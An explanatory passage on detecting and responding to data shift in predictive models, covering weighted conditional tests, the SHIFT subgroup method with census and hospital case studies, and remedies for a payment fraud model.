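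In the example, the best rule is to label PIN frauds "second month" and everything else "first month". It gets 98.5% of the first month's payments right. In the second month it gets only the PIN frauds right. These are 1.2% of payments and have a weight of 2.5, so *A*₂ is 0.03 and the sum is 1.015. If the weights are exact, a test with 2,500 test payments from each month would detect this change about 80% of the time.

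In practice, the analyst has to estimate the weights. When the samples are the same size, the weights are the odds from a domain classifier trained on the features alone. The researchers used logistic regression as the classifier. They estimated the weights on 80% of the second half, tested on the other 20%, and rotated the parts so that every record in that half was tested.

The weights become unreliable when the features have changed a lot. In the paper's simulation with ten features, the target rises by 0.5 in the second sample. When the features had a limited range and the weights were moderate, the test detected the rise in 99.0% of runs with a sample size of 2,000, and its false-alarm rate was 6.4%, compared with the intended 5%. With a sample size of 200, the false-alarm rate was 21.6%. When the features' range was unrestricted and four of their averages differed by one standard deviation,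 the test detected the same rise in only 8.8% of runs, even with a sample size of 2,000.

The cause is a few records with very large weights. For normal features that differ this much, the average squared weight is e⁴, or about 55, so an average over 1,000 weighted records is roughly as noisy as one over 18 unweighted records. A different test, the generalised covariance measure, still detected the rise in 70% of runs. It predicts both the target and the sample label from the features, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. But it lost power in another simulation, where the spread of the target also changed.

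In controlled experiments on real data from 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features, the classifier-based test gave too many false alarms when it used weights estimated by logistic regression. Estimating the weights with a more flexible method reduced this problem considerably. On data about diamonds with six features, most of the weight-based tests had false alarm rates close to the intended rate.

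Any version of the test needs assumptions. The researchers prove that if the features are continuous, any test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every possible pair of continuous distributions has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given change. Two records almost never have exactly the same features, so a difference in their targets could always come from a tiny difference in the features. The test works only if the weights vary smoothly enough for the analyst to estimate them well.

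### Who is affected

A model's average performance can stay steady while the model gets much worse for some customers. Singh and colleagues designed SHIFT to find such subgroups. It needs labelled data from both periods, and the user first chooses the smallest subgroup size and performance loss that matter.

SHIFT works in two stages. The first splits the change in the model's error into a part due to the features and a part due to P(*y* | *x*), and checks whether either part has substantially increased the error in any large enough subgroup. It searches for the worst-affected subgroup in one portion of the data and tests it on the rest, because the worst of many subgroups will always look bad in the data used to select it. If the test finds a substantial increase, the second stage checks whether a change in one feature, or a small set of features, could explain it. SHIFT keeps every explanation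 that the data do not contradict, so a small dataset may leave many candidates.

Singh and colleagues tested a neural network trained on 3,166 census records from Nebraska to predict public health insurance coverage. On 12,000 records from Louisiana, its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% in a subgroup containing half of the people. Using SHIFT, they found that changes in demographic features could explain the drop. They then compared retraining the model for everyone on all features with updating it only for the affected subgroup on the demographic features. The overall AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.730 with full retraining and to 0.748 with the targeted update, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Full retraining also made the model much worse for some people. In the subgroup it harmed most, the AUC was 0.418, compared with 0.664 for the targeted update, but both figures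 are very uncertain.

Their second study concerned a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. The researchers moved it from an academic hospital, with 7,468 records, to a hospital serving poorer patients, with 6,515. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the second hospital's patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as the best explanation for both parts of the change. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the drop in accuracy due to changed features was no longer significant.

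### What to do about a detected change

Whenever a score passes the alarm level, the team should investigate first, because this takes little effort and needs no labels. If the most important feature is one that shoppers cannot influence, the cause is probably a leaked date or a data fault. The team should then repair the data, as in the hospital study, because a model retrained on faulty data will depend on the fault.

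If the data are sound, the team should next run the fraud model on both days and compare its ratings. Doing nothing is reasonable if the change is in features the model doesn't use, or if the calendar explains the change and the model has performed adequately on similar days before. In the Belgian study, adding the type of day to the model's inputs barely improved fraud detection, so a difference between Sundays and weekdays doesn't by itself justify building a new model. The team should still measure performance once the labels arrive, whether or not the domain classifier has found a change.

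Reweighting suits a change in the mix of payments when each kind is as risky as before. The team retrains the model on old labelled payments, using the domain classifier's odds to give more weight to the kinds that are now more common. This requires no new labels. Reweighting helps most if the model is too simple to fit every kind of payment well, since the weights improve the fit for the most common payments today. A flexible model with plenty of examples of every kind gains little, and large weights make its training noisier. Reweighting cannot help with a kind of payment that never occurred in the old data.

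Retraining on new labels is necessary when the link between features and fraud has changed, or when entirely new kinds of payment have appeared and the model handles them badly. If the damage is confined to one subgroup, an update for that subgroup is less likely to harm other customers. Useful labels are hard to get soon enough because investigators mostly check payments that the model already flags as suspicious, not the frauds it now misses. At 4 frauds per 10,000 payments, 1,000 calls to random customers would find less than one fraud on average. Some of those calls would be better used to check payments that the fraud model rates as safe but that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new period.
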